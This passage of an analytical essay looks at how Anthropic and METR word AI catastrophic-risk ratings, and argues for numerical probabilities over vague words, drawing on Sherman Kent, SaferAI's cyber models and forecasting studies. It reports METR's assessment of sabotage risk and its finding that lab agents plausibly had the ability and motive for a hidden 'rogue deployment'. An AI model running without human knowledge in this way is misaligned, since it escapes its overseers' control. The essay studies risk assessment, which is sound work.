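Readers could not tell from the one-word change whether Anthropic had revised its main estimate or its confidence in it. The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence for this reason. Anthropic nearly did this in February, when it rated the risk from new types of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A similar rating for misalignment in August, such as "probably still very low, but we are less sure", would have matched its explanation better than "low" did.

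Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the draft, with access to internal messages, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A one-word rating hides that disagreement. If half the senior staff thought the risk was one in 10,000 and the other half one in 100, an outsider would care more about that gap than about which group prevailed.

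Anthropic also corrected its February assessment from "very low" to "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A search of these found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world danger. It still changed the rating, partly because finding one gap made others more likely.

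This is what Abrahamsson calls completeness uncertainty, since the February assessment had left out those platforms. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. But it gave approximate numbers only for people and exchanges, not for the change in risk, which could be anything from a few per cent to a factor of a hundred.

### METR agrees, for other reasons

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon graph, has reviewed several of these reports with access to material that Anthropic did not publish. In its review of the pilot report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low", although Anthropic had written "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) counted this as an endorsement in the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It may well have been one, but without a scale readers cannot tell whether METR meant to put the risk higher. In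 its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the full phrase, "very low but not negligible".

A May 2026 review by METR shows more clearly that a reviewer can agree with a risk rating without finding the evidence for it adequate. The review covered the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with automated research and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was "very low". METR accepted that conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

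Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The small sample is a larger problem than the missing answer. If a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do a certain job and all of them say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Removing one of the answers raises that limit only to about 15%.

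METR also thought Anthropic had answered too narrow a question. Its rating of "very low" covered only full automation, but AI could speed up AI research considerably, and so cause some of the same dangers, well before it could do all the work.

METR agreed with the rating because it had tested Claude Opus 4.6 itself since the model came out, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. This is reasonable evidence about a model that people have used for three months. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model, so it cannot show that the company had good grounds for the decision.

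Anyone who hears only that METR agreed with "very low" will therefore think better of the February report than METR did. A separate statement of confidence would have solved this, but a number would not, because METR could have accepted "below 0.1%" and still found the evidence poor. The statement might have read "very low risk, low confidence" for the original report and "very low risk, medium confidence" after three months of use. Readers of the public version also cannot repeat METR's check in full, because some of the evidence is unpublished. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), that evidence included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

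### "Serious possibility" and "plausibly"

American intelligence analysts ran into the same difficulty in 1951, when they judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback because he had assumed they were much lower.

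Kent told the story in a 1964 essay on the language of probability. He asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, and their answers, which ranged from 20% to 80%, troubled him most. They had all approved the same sentence, and because the phrase was vague, they had not discovered that they disagreed. The attack never came, but that does not show who was right, since a forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five.

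Kent proposed fixed meanings for a short list of expressions decades before the IPCC did. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. He wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and to use it without adjectives like "serious", which imply a probability without stating it. The experiments by Budescu and his colleagues later confirmed that readers disagree widely about such words even when a key is available.

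METR has used similar language itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, in the words of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

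"Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities. If each of the four companies had a 1% chance of a rogue deployment per year, one would occur about every 25 years on average. At 0.01% a year, the average wait would be about 2,500 years. A government might demand constant monitoring in the first case and an occasional inspection in the second. METR's conclusion is about what the agents could do and might want, so a reader also has to estimate how often they would try and how often they would succeed.

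Kent's rule allows a word like "plausibly" if METR could not estimate the odds at all. If its researchers had a figure in mind, even one uncertain by a factor of ten, publishing it could have helped officials. METR also prepared a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public one. Officials who rely on the public version may therefore lack details as well as a probability.

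### Cyber attacks in numbers

In December 2025 researchers led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine numerical models of how AI could help criminals and other attackers carry out cyber attacks. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack causes. The researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then asked how the estimates would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

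They measured that ability with tests such as Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about this approach, describes a typical question, in which experts estimate the probability that a particular attacker could carry out a particular technique against a particular target, using an AI system that can solve Cybench tasks up to a stated difficulty. Human experts answered some of the questions in several rounds, so they could revise their answers after seeing the others'. The researchers also had AI models play the part of experts. They then combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, so each result was a distribution.

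An invented example shows what this adds to a rating.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks by each, per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each success | £1m | £1.1m |
| Expected damage per year | £10m | £23.8m |

The four changes are each modest, but together they more than double the damage. A company told only that AI raised the risk to "moderate" would not know how to respond. The table shows that the largest increase is in the chance of success, and that bringing this back to 2% would cut the yearly damage to about £16m.

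Multiplying the factors also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose that, at 90% confidence, each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction. If the same mistake affects all four, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81. For a log-normal distribution, the mean would be about 35 times the median if the errors were shared, and 2.4 times if they were independent. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with reactor parts that fail together, as did Froolow with experts who are optimistic about every step.

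Shared mistakes are a danger in models of AI misuse. Every stage relies on scores from puzzles, and a system that solves puzzles well may struggle against a live network whose defenders respond. An expert who overestimates how well puzzle scores predict real attacks will overestimate the help AI gives at every stage. The AI models that play experts may have learned from much the same texts, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their answers separately.

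One reader of the post doubted that all these steps were worthwhile and suspected that experts would give better answers if researchers described the AI system to them and asked directly for the yearly risk. He could be right, because people sometimes judge a whole more accurately than its parts, and Carlsmith worried that long chains of steps push estimates down. With a direct answer, however, critics can only dispute the total. Researchers could collect both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

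Cyber attacks also suit this method because they happen constantly, and insurers and security firms record many of them. Researchers can compare the "without AI" column with those records and later do the same for the other column. Nobody could check a model of sabotage leading to the loss of human control in this way. The numerical alternative is therefore most convincing for cyber attacks, the kind of AI risk that least resembles an existential one.

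### What the European Union accepts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies choose how to express their risk estimates. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic has, agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and may take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format.

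The code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A phrase such as "very low" is therefore probably an acceptable format if the company backs it up. The code is stricter about the levels at which a company must act, which have to be measurable and defined by what models can do. Anthropic's own policy is also most exact about these levels.

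This flexibility made it easier for companies with very different methods to sign, and no company has to invent a figure. But it also makes companies hard to compare. If one developer reports "moderate" risk and another reports a 1–3% chance of €10bn–50bn in damage, officials cannot tell which is more dangerous. Requiring companies to define each word, even with ranges as broad as those in the British risk register, would solve much of this problem while still letting them use words.

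### What vague words cost, and what numbers do to officials

In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues tested whether precision makes forecasts of world events more accurate, which one could reasonably doubt. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on international politics, rounded them to the broad categories that common verbal expressions imply, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, and measured how much accuracy this lost.

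They could do this with a *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a type of event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% has an average score of 0.0196. If an editor replaces 2% with "unlikely", and readers take that to mean 10%, the average score worsens by about a third, to 0.026.

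Friedman and his colleagues found that rounding forecasts, including those about wars and elections, consistently made them less accurate. The most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy because their original estimates contained more information. The result did not depend on very high or low probabilities, questions about the near future, or a particular scoring method.

In 2017 Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numerical estimates had feared the opposite, that officials would trust a number too much.

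In the same research, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially if they were poor at estimating. Numbers may therefore help people who read a risk report but harm the judgement of those who write it. Training could reduce the problem, but forecasters usually improve by learning whether they were right, and no one can give a developer prompt feedback about catastrophes.

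### Rare events without a track record

These studies make a good case for using numbers in ordinary policy, but the case is weaker for events with a chance of one in 10,000. Friedman's forecasters answered questions whose outcomes soon became known, so researchers could check that their precision was real. If Anthropic's staff cannot tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, replacing both with "very low" loses no information. In the survey on AI extinction risk, a change of format cut the public's median estimate by a factor of about 600,000, which suggests that many people cannot make such distinctions. Specialists may do better, and a company could test this by asking its staff the same question in different forms a few weeks apart.

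The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, is also a poor measure of what matters in a catastrophe. If the true chance of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the average score worsens by only about 0.0001. If the true chance is 2% and the forecaster says 10%, it worsens by 65 times as much. But the first mistake makes the expected loss 100 times too high, while the second makes it only five times too high. A study could therefore find that rounding very small probabilities loses little accuracy, even when the rounding greatly distorts the expected loss.

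Existing verbal scales do not help much here either. Kent's "almost certainly not" covers roughly 2–12%, and the lowest category that American intelligence agencies now use is 1–5%. A developer would need a scale with several steps below 1%, each perhaps ten times smaller than the last. Such a scale would require a company to say roughly how likely it believes the risk is, and would let reviewers such as METR disagree in the same terms, but it would not settle the dispute over whether anyone can justify a probability of extinction.

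Numerical estimates of catastrophic risk would take a long time to test. If a company put the risk at 1% in every report and published three reports a year, about a century would have to pass without a catastrophe to cast serious doubt on the figure. But developers could also forecast smaller events that their arguments imply should be rare, such as a model breaking into a real outside system during a test. These events happen often enough to check the forecasts. If Anthropic had written in February that there was a 2% chance of such an incident before its next report, readers in August could have judged how far to trust its other estimates.
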